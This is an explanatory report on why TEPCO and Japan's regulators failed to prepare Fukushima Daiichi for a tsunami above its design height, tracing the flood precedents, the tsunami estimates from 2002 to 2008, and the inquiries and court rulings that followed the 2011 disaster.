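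TEPCO examined the Blayais flood but did nothing in response, and explained why in 2013. Its reviewers had looked for the cause of the flood and found that the French defences had not allowed for the force of waves. They then confirmed that Japanese designs took account of the most severe tsunamis and high tides conceivable. They did not consider how easily a flood could knock out all sources of power, or what the French were doing about it.

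It was a reasonable check on whether the same mistake had occurred in Japan, but it relied on the Japanese flood estimates being right. If the reviewers had asked what would happen to their own plant if water reached the site for any reason, they would have had to look at the basements.

In March 2001, a line fault cut off outside power to the Maanshan plant in Taiwan. Its emergency generators failed to start, causing a station blackout. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission and NISA told TEPCO to investigate. TEPCO answered that its inspections and maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely, and that it could deal with one at an early stage. The authorities accepted this and closed the matter. TEPCO's answer agreed with their own view, as a working group of the commission had concluded in 1993 that blackouts were less likely in Japan than abroad because its power supplies were so reliable.

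TEPCO also knew about Madras, but says the event received no attention or evaluation because it was rated Level 0. The company did review how watertight its own pumps and motors were in response, as a long-term measure, but it considered only the Madras pumps and how they had flooded. It also thought its method of estimating tsunami heights, new in 2002, was cautious enough.

Japan had a chance to learn more in person at an IAEA workshop on flooding at nuclear plants, planned for 29 August to 2 September 2005 at Kalpakkam. UN News' *UN convenes scientists to study nuclear power plant risks from natural disasters* (2005) announced that 17 countries would take part and that France would present Blayais as a case study. Japan was to provide guidance and share its experience of protecting reactors from earthquakes and tsunamis. Akira Omoto, the IAEA's director of nuclear power, said that some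 coastal plants "may need to take a renewed look at this external hazard".

The programme brought the floods at Blayais and Madras to the attention of Japan, which was attending largely as an expert. The announcements came out before the workshop, so they do not show whether the Japanese delegates learned anything from it, and they do not name any delegates from TEPCO or NISA.

News of the flooding at Madras spread less widely outside the nuclear industry. Sugimoto (2015), in *Lessons unlearned in Japan before 2011*, recalls working at the Japanese embassy in Jakarta at the time of the tsunami and receiving no information about the flooded plant. The Japanese government was concentrating on reconstruction and tsunami warning systems, and few tsunami scientists noticed what had happened at Madras. An embassy in Indonesia had no obvious reason to be told about an Indian reactor, so this recollection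 is little evidence of what the nuclear authorities knew. It does suggest that people working on the tsunami exchanged little information with those working on reactor safety.

Miyasaka found that even the journals of Japan's nuclear societies rarely mentioned the floods at Blayais or Madras, and doubted that anyone had studied them seriously. Independent engineers and scientists may therefore not have pressed for changes because they knew too little about the floods, but ignorance cannot explain TEPCO's own inaction.

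TEPCO has said it had reasons not to look too closely at foreign accidents. New measures would cost money and create extra work, much of it for the same nuclear division whose departments screened the foreign reports. Senior managers took no part in the first screening. The company also feared that admitting a flood could exceed the design basis might help opponents who were suing to cancel a plant's permit, or lead to a long shutdown. TEPCO gave this explanation after critics had dismissed its 2012 accident report as self-justification, so it was under pressure to find fault with itself. But the explanation fits what its reviewers did. In each case they found a reason why the foreign accident would not recur in Japan and did not investigate further.

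In January 2006 NISA convened a study group on flooding, partly because of the flood at Madras and partly because of internal flooding at plants in the United States. TEPCO attended as an observer.

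## 2002 to 2011: the tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

NISA ran the January 2006 study group with its technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, to examine what a flood would do to a plant. The group assumed that a tsunami rose one metre above the ground around the buildings and stayed there indefinitely. Seawater would then keep entering through openings, and much of the electrical and motor-driven equipment would stop working. TEPCO called such a result unsurprising in its 2012 accident report, quoted in *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026).

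Because TEPCO attended, both the regulator and the plant's owner had this finding years before the disaster. Nuclear engineers probably learned little from it. Junichi Matsumoto, a TEPCO nuclear manager, said in May 2012 that everyone in the profession knew water above ground level would enter the buildings and knock out the power supply. The result was also easier to dismiss because it assumed an endless flood, whereas a real tsunami drains away. People still disagreed about whether the sea could rise above ground level, and TEPCO's official estimate was that it could not.

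### From 3.1 metres to 5.7

TEPCO measures heights at the plant from a reference level at the port of Onahama, 0.727 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. On that scale, Units 1 to 4 stood on ground at 10 metres, Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres, and the seawater pumps at 4 metres.

When TEPCO obtained permits for the six units, between 1966 and 1972, Japan had no guideline for choosing a design tsunami, so the company used the highest level on record. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)*, published in December 2011, this was 3.122 metres, from the tsunami that followed the 1960 earthquake in Chile. Those waves had crossed the Pacific, and their height did not show how high a tsunami from a large earthquake off Fukushima could be.

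The first revision came from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). Engineers using it began with past tsunamis whose heights on the coast had been reliably recorded. For each one, they modelled the fault, the surface along which the rock had slipped, and adjusted the model until the calculated heights matched the records. They then scaled the model to the earthquake they were designing for and ran many simulations, varying the fault's properties within reasonable limits. They added the tide to the highest result to get the design height.

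The method gave tsunami heights that averaged about twice the largest recorded ones and exceeded around 98 per cent of them, so the society's subcommittee added no further safety margin. But the doubling only protected a plant against errors in modelling known earthquakes. It gave no protection against earthquakes in places where none was on record, because there was no model to start from. The method also excluded tsunamis too old to have left reliable records, and the published text contained no warning of this for users.

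In July 2000 Nobuo Shuto, who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether it should study what a tsunami above the design height would do to a plant. The secretariat, which included TEPCO and the power industry's research institute, replied that the aim was to set a height that guaranteed important equipment would stay dry. Since a nuclear plant must never release radioactivity, they found it hard to adopt an approach that planned for larger waves. In January 2002, however, TEPCO and other companies told NISA that the method gave a maximum for construction purposes, and that a higher tsunami could not be ruled out scientifically.

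In March 2002 TEPCO applied the method and predicted water levels of 5.4 to 5.7 metres. It raised the motors of the seawater pumps that cooled Unit 6's emergency generators so that their lower ends stood at 5.8 metres, 10 centimetres above the highest prediction. NISA gave no particular instructions. As Acton and Hibbs point out, it neither reviewed the analysis nor updated the licence, although the new design height was well above the ground on which the pumps stood. They also criticise the method for considering only the water level, not the force of the waves or the debris they carry.

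### An earthquake where none was on record

On 31 July 2002, five months after the civil engineers published their method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued its long-term evaluation of earthquakes along the Japan Trench. The trench runs offshore from Sanriku in the north, past Fukushima, to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo. The evaluation concerned tsunami earthquakes, which raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. Three had struck near the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Because they had not clearly recurred in one place, the headquarters concluded that the next could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima.

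Three earthquakes in 400 years is about one every 133 years. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − *e*^(−30/133), or about 20 per cent. This matches the evaluation's figure for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, as cited by 失敗学会, Japan's Association for the Study of Failure. That figure applied to the whole trench. The chance off Fukushima alone was lower, because one earthquake breaks only part of the trench.

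The location mattered so much because a long fault sends its strongest waves out at right angles to its length. An earthquake off Sanriku sends them mainly toward the Sanriku coast and out across the Pacific, so weaker waves reach Fukushima, farther south. If the same fault lay opposite Fukushima, the strongest waves would reach the plant. The 2002 method had no tsunami source along the trench off Fukushima. Seismologists who relied on the past four centuries of records expected earthquakes off Fukushima to reach at most about magnitude 7.5 and to occur closer to shore than the trench, like one in 1938. A magnitude 8.2 earthquake releases about 11 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.5.

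After the disaster, the government's Investigation Committee interviewed several seismologists and found that scientists had disagreed about the evaluation (*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, 2012). Kunihiko Shimazaki, who supported it, argued that the historical record was too short to exclude any part of the trench. Others held to the conventional view that tsunami earthquakes happened only in particular areas. Many also believed that earthquakes repeat past patterns, so unprecedented ones would not occur.

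The government did not treat the evaluation as settled either. At the Cabinet Office's request, the evaluation's preface warned about the limits of the data. In 2006 the Central Disaster Management Council left the Fukushima earthquake out of its planning because no such event was on record. That decision gave TEPCO a respectable precedent for doubting the evaluation, but the council was choosing earthquakes for general disaster planning, and a nuclear plant had to withstand much rarer events.

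### How TEPCO arrived at 15.7 metres

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its seismic design guide and, for the first time, explicitly required reactor designers to consider tsunamis. The guide's only requirement on the subject was that plants remain safe in a tsunami that was extremely rare but still reasonable to expect during their lifetime. The drafting panel had several seismologists but no tsunami specialist, and it did not discuss what "extremely rare" meant. For earthquakes, the guide required designers to consider any fault that might have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Some of the people involved assumed a similar period applied to tsunamis, even though the simulations relied on written records only a few centuries long.

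NISA ordered companies to check their existing plants against the new guide. Its instructions resembled the 2002 method but also called for using the latest knowledge, so TEPCO's civil engineers had to decide whether to use the long-term evaluation. Around December 2007, they decided to use it. TEPCO sought outside advice in February 2008 and was told that nobody could rule out a large earthquake near the trench off Fukushima and that the calculation should include one.

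A TEPCO subsidiary ran the calculation that spring. It took the fault model for the Sanriku earthquake from the 2002 method and moved it to the stretch of trench that was worst for the plant. The calculated tsunami reached 9.3 metres near Unit 2, 10.2 metres near Unit 5 and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. The first two heights were below the ground level of the nearby reactors, but the third was well above the 10-metre ground level of Units 1 to 4.

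TEPCO's account and the court evidence that Okuyama uses both show that the 15.7-metre figure from the 2008 simulations was based on the long-term evaluation. TEPCO made a separate calculation later that year for the earthquake of 869. Acton and Hibbs, who wrote a year after the disaster, instead say the 2008 simulations assumed a repeat of the 869 earthquake.

### The decision of summer 2008

TEPCO's civil engineers thought the calculation meant the plant needed new defences. The managers above them were mostly reactor specialists. Masao Yoshida, who headed the nuclear asset management department, later described himself as almost an amateur on tsunamis.

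Around 10 June the engineers presented the results to Yoshida and to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. Muto asked for details of the hazard calculation, ways to reduce flooding of the 4-metre ground, the permits needed for an offshore barrier, and measures to protect equipment. At a second meeting on 31 July, the engineers estimated that a barrier could cut the height of water running up the site to 1 or 2 metres. It would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. The managers objected that it might protect the plant while endangering neighbouring villages, which the public would not accept.

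Muto then decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the long-term evaluation. TEPCO would build defences if the study showed they were necessary. Until then, it would check the plant against the 2002 method and ask the experts on the society's committee to accept this plan. Muto's superior, Ichiro Takekuro, heard about the decision by August and did not overturn it.

The stated reason for more study was that nobody had settled how to turn the long-term evaluation into a design height. Muto and Yoshida also said later that they did not believe such a tsunami would come. They thought the evaluation had not specified the earthquake's location or size, and that the engineers had simply put a Sanriku earthquake where it would do the most harm. The objection about location was fair, but the evaluation did give a magnitude, about 8.2 according to TEPCO's own report.

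Asking for a study was defensible while seismologists disagreed. Keeping the old design height in the meantime, with no temporary protection, was harder to defend. Kazuhiko Yamashita, Yoshida's deputy, told prosecutors that he had felt uncomfortable with the 15.7-metre figure and thought it unrealistic to build for it, but acknowledged that there was no particular scientific ground for rejecting it. Toshiaki Sakai, who managed the civil engineers, saw the decision as "buying time". His subordinate Makoto Takao testified that he "lost heart". Another engineer, Toshimichi Kaneto, expected the study to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, since no available evidence contradicted the evaluation.

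They gave this evidence years later, after the disaster, so their actions at the time are more convincing. On 23 July 2008, eight days before Muto's decision, Takao told other nuclear operators that TEPCO's engineers were working on the assumption that they should take the long-term evaluation into account. In July 2009 his group proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami defences. The manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment asked how TEPCO could bring busy manufacturers a problem with no agreed water level. Sakai had no good answer, because Muto's decision had left the water level to the civil engineers' society. TEPCO formally sent the society its request only in June 2009, and expected a conclusion in October 2012.

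TEPCO's chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and president, Masataka Shimizu, learned at a meeting in February 2009 that a tsunami of about 14 metres might hit the plant, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*. A wider working group did not start until August 2010, to consider what tsunami defences TEPCO might have to build if the society's study required them.

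### The tsunami of 869 and what NISA knew

While TEPCO waited, a second line of evidence grew stronger. In 869 a great earthquake and tsunami, known as Jogan, had struck the coast north of the plant. Researchers were working out how far the tsunami had reached from the sand and mud it left inland. Tohoku Electric, which owns the Onagawa plant, had estimated from a survey by 1990 that the water went about 3 kilometres inland on the Sendai plain. In 2001 another team reported similar deposits at Soma, in Fukushima Prefecture. In 2010 researchers published an estimate that such tsunamis occurred roughly every 450 to 800 years.

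In October 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper with a model of the 869 earthquake. TEPCO used the model to calculate tsunami heights of 8.6 to 9.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, enough to flood the seawater pumps but not the ground around the reactors. Yoshida did not expect this tsunami either, and added it to the questions for the civil engineers' society.

That December, an expert told TEPCO that it could either prepare for the tsunami in the long-term evaluation or ignore it, but would need positive evidence to ignore it. He suggested looking for tsunami deposits along the Fukushima coast. In the winter of 2009 to 2010, TEPCO found deposits from the 869 tsunami about 10 kilometres north of the plant and none to the south. It concluded that it needed more research to establish the source of that tsunami. The lack of deposits to the south was weak evidence of safety,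 since a coast doesn't always preserve them.

| Date | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | Earthquake behind the figure | How TEPCO used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Chile, 1960 | Design height in the licence |
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | Known earthquakes, modelled by the 2002 method | Voluntary new design height |
| Spring 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Sanriku model moved to the trench off Fukushima | "Trial calculation" |
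| Late 2008 | 8.6–9.2 m | Satake's model of the 869 earthquake | "Trial calculation" |
| February 2009 | 5.4–6.1 m | 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | Updated design height |
| 11 March 2011 | About 13 m at the shore | Magnitude 9.0 | Actual tsunami, estimated from the flooding |

After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, TEPCO reassessed the plant and still took 5.7 metres as the maximum tsunami height, according to USC Today's *Fukushima disaster was preventable, new study finds*. This was lower than the company's 2009 update.

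NISA knew about the problem posed by the 869 tsunami before it knew about TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate. Members of a working group reviewing TEPCO's seismic checks raised the 869 earthquake in June 2009, and in July NISA told the company to respond appropriately as research progressed. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) also appears to date a briefing for NISA on the 869 tsunami to that August or September. NISA therefore had reason to ask for TEPCO's other calculations.

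TEPCO presented the 2008 estimates to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, said he had never seen them before and told the company to respond quickly if the numbers were right. TEPCO later pointed out that the government had not ordered immediate action.

That same week, TEPCO was trying to influence what the government published about the 869 earthquake. In their draft of a new edition of the long-term evaluation, officials warned that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast as far south as central Fukushima. At a private meeting on 3 March, TEPCO asked them to change wording that could suggest earthquakes like the 869 one had happened repeatedly. A draft dated 8 March included a new statement that there was not enough data to tell whether they had. TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the text to reflect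 the state of knowledge. Okuyama objects that a company with an interest in the result should not have negotiated scientific wording in private.

### What the probabilities meant

Suppose that a tsunami above a certain height has a yearly chance *p*, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of at least one such tsunami in *n* years is 1 minus the chance of escaping every year:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

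An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 per cent, chance of happening at least once while a plant runs for 40 years. In 2008 Muto saw a graph that put the chance of a tsunami above the existing design height at about that level. The table compares it with other figures from Okuyama.

| Event or target | Yearly chance | Chance over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami above the design height, as shown to Muto in 2008 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 4% |
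| Tsunami above the 10-metre ground, by an estimate from 2010 | Slightly below 1 in 10,000 | Slightly below 0.4% |
| Failure of a reactor's containment, the regulator's rough goal | 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% |
| Event that designers could generally ignore | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004% |

The risk of containment failure from a flood is the chance of the flood multiplied by the chance that it causes containment failure. Okuyama argues that the second chance was close to one for water above the 10-metre ground. If so, the risk from tsunamis alone was nearly ten times the goal for containment failure, based on the 2010 estimate. TEPCO could have met the goal without stopping the water at the shore by making the plant able to survive nine floods out of ten.

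A flood that disabled only the seawater pumps would have left the plant with its air-cooled generators and other backups. But such a flood had a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000, so those backups would have had to work 99 times out of 100 to meet the same goal.

In 2002 and 2004 TEPCO published estimates of the yearly chance of containment failure at Units 1 to 4, ranging from 1.0 to 1.5 in 100 million. TEPCO counted only causes inside the plant and left out earthquakes and tsunamis. In December 2004 it already had an estimate of slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year for a tsunami rising above the plant's 10-metre ground level, several hundred times the published chance of containment failure.

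The tsunami probabilities were uncertain. The civil engineers' society had surveyed specialists on how much weight to give competing theories, including the one in the long-term evaluation, and counted seismologists' answers four times as heavily as the others. TEPCO says the method was still under development in 2011. The Investigation Committee records that the company had also put the chance of a tsunami exceeding the design height at around 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the figure on the graph shown to Muto, and had concluded that the risk to the reactor cores was not high.

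The same arithmetic helps to explain why waiting seemed acceptable. Waiting from July 2008 until October 2012, when TEPCO expected the civil engineers' conclusion, meant a delay of just over four years. On the figures Muto had seen, the chance of a tsunami rising above the 10-metre ground level in that time was less than 0.05 per cent. But building a barrier afterwards would have taken about four more years, and a single flood threatened several reactors at once.

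### Protection at Tokai and Onagawa

A barrier begun in July 2008 would probably have been unfinished in March 2011, but smaller works could have been ready. Material for a February 2008 meeting with Katsumata had already listed better waterproofing of buildings, tighter seals on doors and pipe openings, and spare motors for the seawater pumps.

The Japan Atomic Power Company, in which TEPCO held shares, did similar work at its Tokai-2 plant, about 160 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. The company had attended the July 2008 meeting where Takao explained the new tsunami estimates. Between December 2008 and September 2009 it fitted waterproof doors and other flood barriers to the buildings for 33 million yen, a tiny fraction of the cost of TEPCO's proposed barrier.

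The company also built a wall to protect two pits containing seawater pumps, and was still sealing the pipe openings when the 2011 tsunami came. Water entered the unsealed pit and disabled a pump that cooled one emergency generator. The sealed pit stayed dry, so the pumps for the other two generators survived. Acton and Hibbs judge that the plant would almost certainly have lost all three generators without this work.

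Tokai-2 is good evidence that partial protection can be worthwhile before anyone agrees on the worst possible tsunami. It does not prove that identical doors would have saved Fukushima Daiichi, where up to 5.5 metres of water stood around the reactors. At that depth, still water presses on the bottom of a door with about 5.5 tonnes per square metre, and moving water and debris add more. A Tokyo court estimated in 2022 that stronger watertight works might have taken about two years. A higher court reversed that court's ruling against four former executives in 2025, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

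The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, escaped serious damage in 2011 because Tohoku Electric had moved the site to higher ground and farther from the sea before construction. A civil engineer who knew the area's tsunamis had insisted on the move. The plant lost four of its five grid lines in 2011. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kanoğlu, 2015) describes the tsunami at Onagawa as about as high as at Fukushima Daiichi.

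Tokai-2 is a fairer comparison than Onagawa for TEPCO's choices in 2008 because it was also an existing plant. Onagawa's owner acted before construction began, while TEPCO would have had to alter a working plant and explain why a site it had called safe now needed protection.

### Why earthquake lessons travelled farther

On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck about 9 kilometres from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant. The strongest shaking there reached 680 gal (1 gal is 1 cm/s²), compared with a design value of 273 gal. The four reactors that were running or starting up shut down safely. But the ground sank beneath equipment connected to a transformer, which started a fire, and a jammed door initially kept staff out of the emergency response office.

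Plants across Japan made changes in response, and the IAEA credits those changes with helping the plants withstand the 2011 earthquake. At Fukushima Daiichi, the shaking exceeded the design values at Units 2, 3 and 5. TEPCO found no damage to safety equipment in the areas it could inspect.

Instruments at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had recorded shaking two and a half times the design value, so nobody could question whether such an earthquake was possible, and TEPCO had to deal with the problem before it could restart the plant. The 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, by contrast, came from a model, and managers could send it away for review. The floods at Blayais and Madras were actual events, but they had happened abroad and ended safely.

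Japan's rules and institutions also gave earthquakes more attention than tsunamis. The 2006 guide set detailed requirements for shaking, and a NISA official told Acton and Hibbs that much of the agency's funding went to earthquake safety. Members of the civil engineers' tsunami subcommittee later described an unspoken division of labour in the industry, in which civil engineers calculated the water level and built any seawall, and left the reactor equipment to other specialists. TEPCO's civil engineers rarely had a chance to speak to senior managers. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet the managers in the smoking room.

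The response to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa may have delayed work on tsunamis. NISA and the companies gave priority to rechecking whether plants could withstand shaking, and TEPCO's interim report on Fukushima Daiichi in March 2008 left tsunamis for the final report. Muto and Yoshida said they were occupied with restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa when they made their decision. The civil engineers responsible for tsunami estimates belonged to the centre managing that plant's recovery.

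The safe shutdown of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007 could also have encouraged false confidence about floods. Buildings and pipes usually have reserve strength, so shaking somewhat above the design value does not necessarily destroy them. Flooding above the design height is more likely to cause severe damage because of the cliff-edge effect. The 2011 tsunami exceeded Fukushima Daiichi's design height by a slightly smaller proportion than the 2007 shaking had exceeded Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's design value.

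Within weeks of the disaster, NISA ordered coastal plants to build seawalls at least 15 metres high. Experts in the government and industry told Acton and Hibbs that the order was a response to political pressure, and that nobody had calculated the height for any particular site.

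## 2011 to 2026: inquiries and courts on whether the disaster was foreseeable

Between 2011 and 2015, four major reviews found that TEPCO and its regulators had failed to prepare for dangers they could have recognised. Japan's Supreme Court has since ruled that the state was not liable and that two former TEPCO executives were not guilty of negligence. The reviewers and the judges were often answering different questions, but they also disagreed about some of the evidence, especially how much trust the long-term evaluation of 2002 deserved.

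### The case that the disaster was preventable

The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012. The government's own Investigation Committee, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, published an interim report in December 2011 and a final one in July 2012. Acton and Hibbs wrote their study between the committee's interim and final reports. The IAEA issued its full account in 2015.

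| Review | Protection it thought was missing | Main causes it named |
|---|---|---|
| Diet commission | Measures that US plants adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Regulators who gave way to the industry; TEPCO's fear of shutdowns and lawsuits |
| Government committee | Manuals, training and equipment for losing all power at several reactors | Nobody had planned for a tsunami above the design height |
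| Acton and Hibbs | Generators on higher ground or in watertight rooms, protected pumps, a second way to remove heat | A dependent regulator, narrow professional circles, belief that a severe accident was impossible |
| IAEA | Temporary protection while TEPCO studied its higher tsunami estimates | A widespread assumption that such an accident was unthinkable; divided regulation |

The Diet commission made the harshest judgment. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* quotes its description of a "manmade disaster" that resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power Co." According to the commission, TEPCO resisted new safety rules because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in court, and the regulators let it. The commission also cited B.5.b, a set of US measures that prepared plants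 for fires or explosions that destroyed large parts of a site. NISA knew about these measures but did not pass them on to the companies. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had adopted them.

A US safety expert likewise told Acton and Hibbs that some American plants had B.5.b equipment that might have saved the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The US authorities have published little about B.5.b, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the measures would have helped.

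Hatamura's committee concentrated on how unprepared the staff were for the loss of power. They had no manuals for restoring instruments and power supplies in those conditions or for releasing pressure from the containment, and TEPCO had not trained them for such an emergency or stored the necessary materials. In its interim report, the committee criticised the operators of Units 1 and 3 for delays in cooling, but did not claim that faster work would have prevented the explosions. Better preparation would have helped in any long blackout, so TEPCO had reason to prepare even without a tsunami forecast.

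Acton and Hibbs explain in the most detail why people thought a severe accident was impossible. A senior executive told them that the industry took the "short" station blackout in Japan's design guide to mean 30 minutes or less. Companies also accepted unlimited liability for nuclear accidents, apparently at their own request, to show local people how confident they were. In February 2011, NISA allowed Unit 1 to run for another ten years after a review that focused on ageing equipment and did not reassess the tsunami danger.

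NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Retired regulators took jobs with power companies, and industry specialists worked for NISA's technical support body. Some officials told Acton and Hibbs that NISA had no authority to order protection against tsunamis. The law quoted in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) makes this doubtful. Under that law, the minister could order a company to alter, move or stop using a plant that did not meet the technical standards, which required appropriate measures wherever a tsunami was likely to damage a reactor facility.

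Acton and Hibbs compare Fukushima Daiichi with plants abroad to show that better protection was practical before 2011. The Chinshan plant in Taiwan, which has essentially the same design as Fukushima Daiichi Units 2 and 3, stands 12 metres above the sea. It had extra gas-turbine generators at 22 metres and water reservoirs at 62 metres. Most German reactors had at least four emergency diesel generators, plus others designed to withstand hazards from outside the plant. Several Swiss plants could draw cooling water from wells.

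These examples show that the engineering was ordinary, but they are weaker evidence that Japan had fallen behind a common international standard. Neither Germany nor France required a second heat sink, and some European experts thought Fukushima Daiichi probably met the American rules on station blackout. A standard that combines Taiwan's high ground, Germany's generators and Switzerland's wells is stricter than the one most countries applied, and much easier to devise after learning which equipment failed.

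### How the lower courts divided

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims even if it was not at fault, so a court could order TEPCO to pay without finding that the company should have foreseen the tsunami. People suing the state had to show that the minister had acted unlawfully by not ordering TEPCO to improve the plant, and that such an order would have prevented the accident.

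In October 2017 the Fukushima District Court ordered the state and TEPCO to pay ¥500 million to about 2,900 people. According to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017), Judge Hideki Kanazawa found that both could have used the 2002 evaluation to foresee the danger, and called the government's inaction "extremely unreasonable". In an October 2022 presentation, Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for TEPCO shareholders, listed seven rulings from 2017 to 2021 that found the company negligent. He was arguing for one side, and other courts had ruled differently.

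Some judges accepted that the tsunami was foreseeable but still cleared the state. Japan's education and science ministry has published a digest of one such case (MEXT, 2026). The court found that the state could have foreseen a tsunami above the ground level of the reactors, although foreseeability was not necessarily high. It was not convinced that an order would have prevented the loss of power. It also gave the state wide discretion over which measures to require, because the choice depended on highly specialised scientific judgment.

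In another case, whose judgment MEXT has also published, the residents tried to make the dispute less dependent on tsunamis. They argued that the events that had to be foreseeable were the loss of all alternating current and the loss of the ultimate heat sink, and that a probabilistic study would have revealed both dangers by about 2002. The defendants replied that the residents were confusing what a person can legally foresee with what engineers assume for analysis. The court concluded that a duty to keep the cooling systems powered was ultimately a duty to guard against foreseeable earthquakes and tsunamis.

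This may be legally sound, since a court has to decide what a particular person should have done about a particular danger. But engineers have good reason to take the residents' approach, because they can prepare for a blackout without knowing what will cause it. A mobile generator, for example, is useful after a flood, a fire or an earthquake.

### Whether a seawall would have worked

On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state was not liable in four lawsuits brought by about 3,700 residents. AP reported that this was the court's first ruling on the state's responsibility for the disaster. ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022) later described the ruling as a finding that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The court's official summary instead bases the ruling on the finding that an order from the minister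 would not have prevented the accident.

The court first considered what the minister would have ordered. Before 2011, Japanese companies protected reactors by keeping the sea off the site, building a seawall or breakwater if they expected a tsunami to reach it. The judges found no prevailing view at the time that such structures were insufficient, and no other reason to consider them so. They therefore assumed that TEPCO would have built a seawall to stop the tsunami in its 2008 estimate, an estimate they considered reasonable and suitably cautious.

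They then compared that estimate with what happened. The 2002 evaluation had expected an earthquake with a tsunami magnitude (a measure based on wave size) of about 8.2, but the actual figure was 9.1. The estimated flood depth near the main buildings was no more than about 2.6 metres, but the water reached 5.5 metres. In the estimate, water rose above the 10-metre ground only at the south-east of the site, but in 2011 a large volume also came over the eastern side, where a wall designed for the estimate might have offered little protection. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, quotes the court's conclusion that an accident "would still be a substantial possibility".

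The comparison is convincing if a seawall was the only remedy. But TEPCO's staff had listed waterproofing as an option in February 2008, and the owner of Tokai-2 was fitting watertight doors by the end of that year. The court assumed that the minister would have ordered only what the industry usually did, and so treated the weakness of that practice as a reason to excuse the regulator.

Justice Mamoru Miura dissented on this point. He considered the 2002 evaluation reliable enough to require action, and thought the minister could have ordered watertight buildings as well as a seawall. He concluded that TEPCO would probably have avoided the accident with both, so the state should share liability. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the majority's decision left TEPCO solely responsible for just over ¥1.4 billion in damages in the four cases.

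### The executives in court

On 13 July 2022, less than four weeks later, the Tokyo District Court came to a very different conclusion about what would have prevented the disaster. In a suit that TEPCO shareholders had brought on the company's behalf, the court ordered four former managers, Tsunehisa Katsumata, Masataka Shimizu, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. This is believed to be the largest award a Japanese court has ever made. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, attributes about ¥1.6 trillion of the sum to decommissioning the plant and ¥4.6 trillion to decontamination and similar work, which leaves about ¥7.1 trillion for compensating victims.

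The presiding judge, Yoshihide Asakura, had visited the plant in October 2021, the first judge in any of the Fukushima cases to do so. He found the 2002 evaluation scientifically reliable and said the executives "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility". In his view, TEPCO could have prevented the disaster by making the reactor buildings and other key areas watertight. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the court noted some rooms at Fukushima Daiichi and at other companies' plants were already watertight. This evidence is difficult to reconcile with the Supreme Court's description of an industry that relied on seawalls.

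Watertight rooms might still have failed if TEPCO had designed them only for the flood it had estimated. Still water 2.6 metres deep presses on a 2-metre-high door at ground level with an average of 1.6 tonnes per square metre. At a depth of 5.5 metres, the average is 4.5 tonnes per square metre, almost three times as much. Deeper water could also have entered through ventilation openings above the expected flood level. A generator on a hill would have stayed dry in either flood, but it would have needed dry switchboards and cables to be of any use.

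Courts ruled for the executives at every stage of a separate criminal case. Public prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to prosecute Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto. The charges concerned injuries from the explosions and the deaths of 44 patients whose health worsened during or after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019 because it doubted that the 2002 evaluation was objectively reliable. It also reasoned that TEPCO might not have finished any protective works by March 2011, so only a shutdown would certainly have prevented the disaster. The prosecution therefore had to prove that the executives had known enough to be obliged to shut the plant down.

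The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made Muto's and Takekuro's acquittals final. Newsday reported that the court ruled officials could not have predicted a tsunami of that size from the 2002 evaluation. Katsumata had died in October 2024, and the court dropped the case against him.

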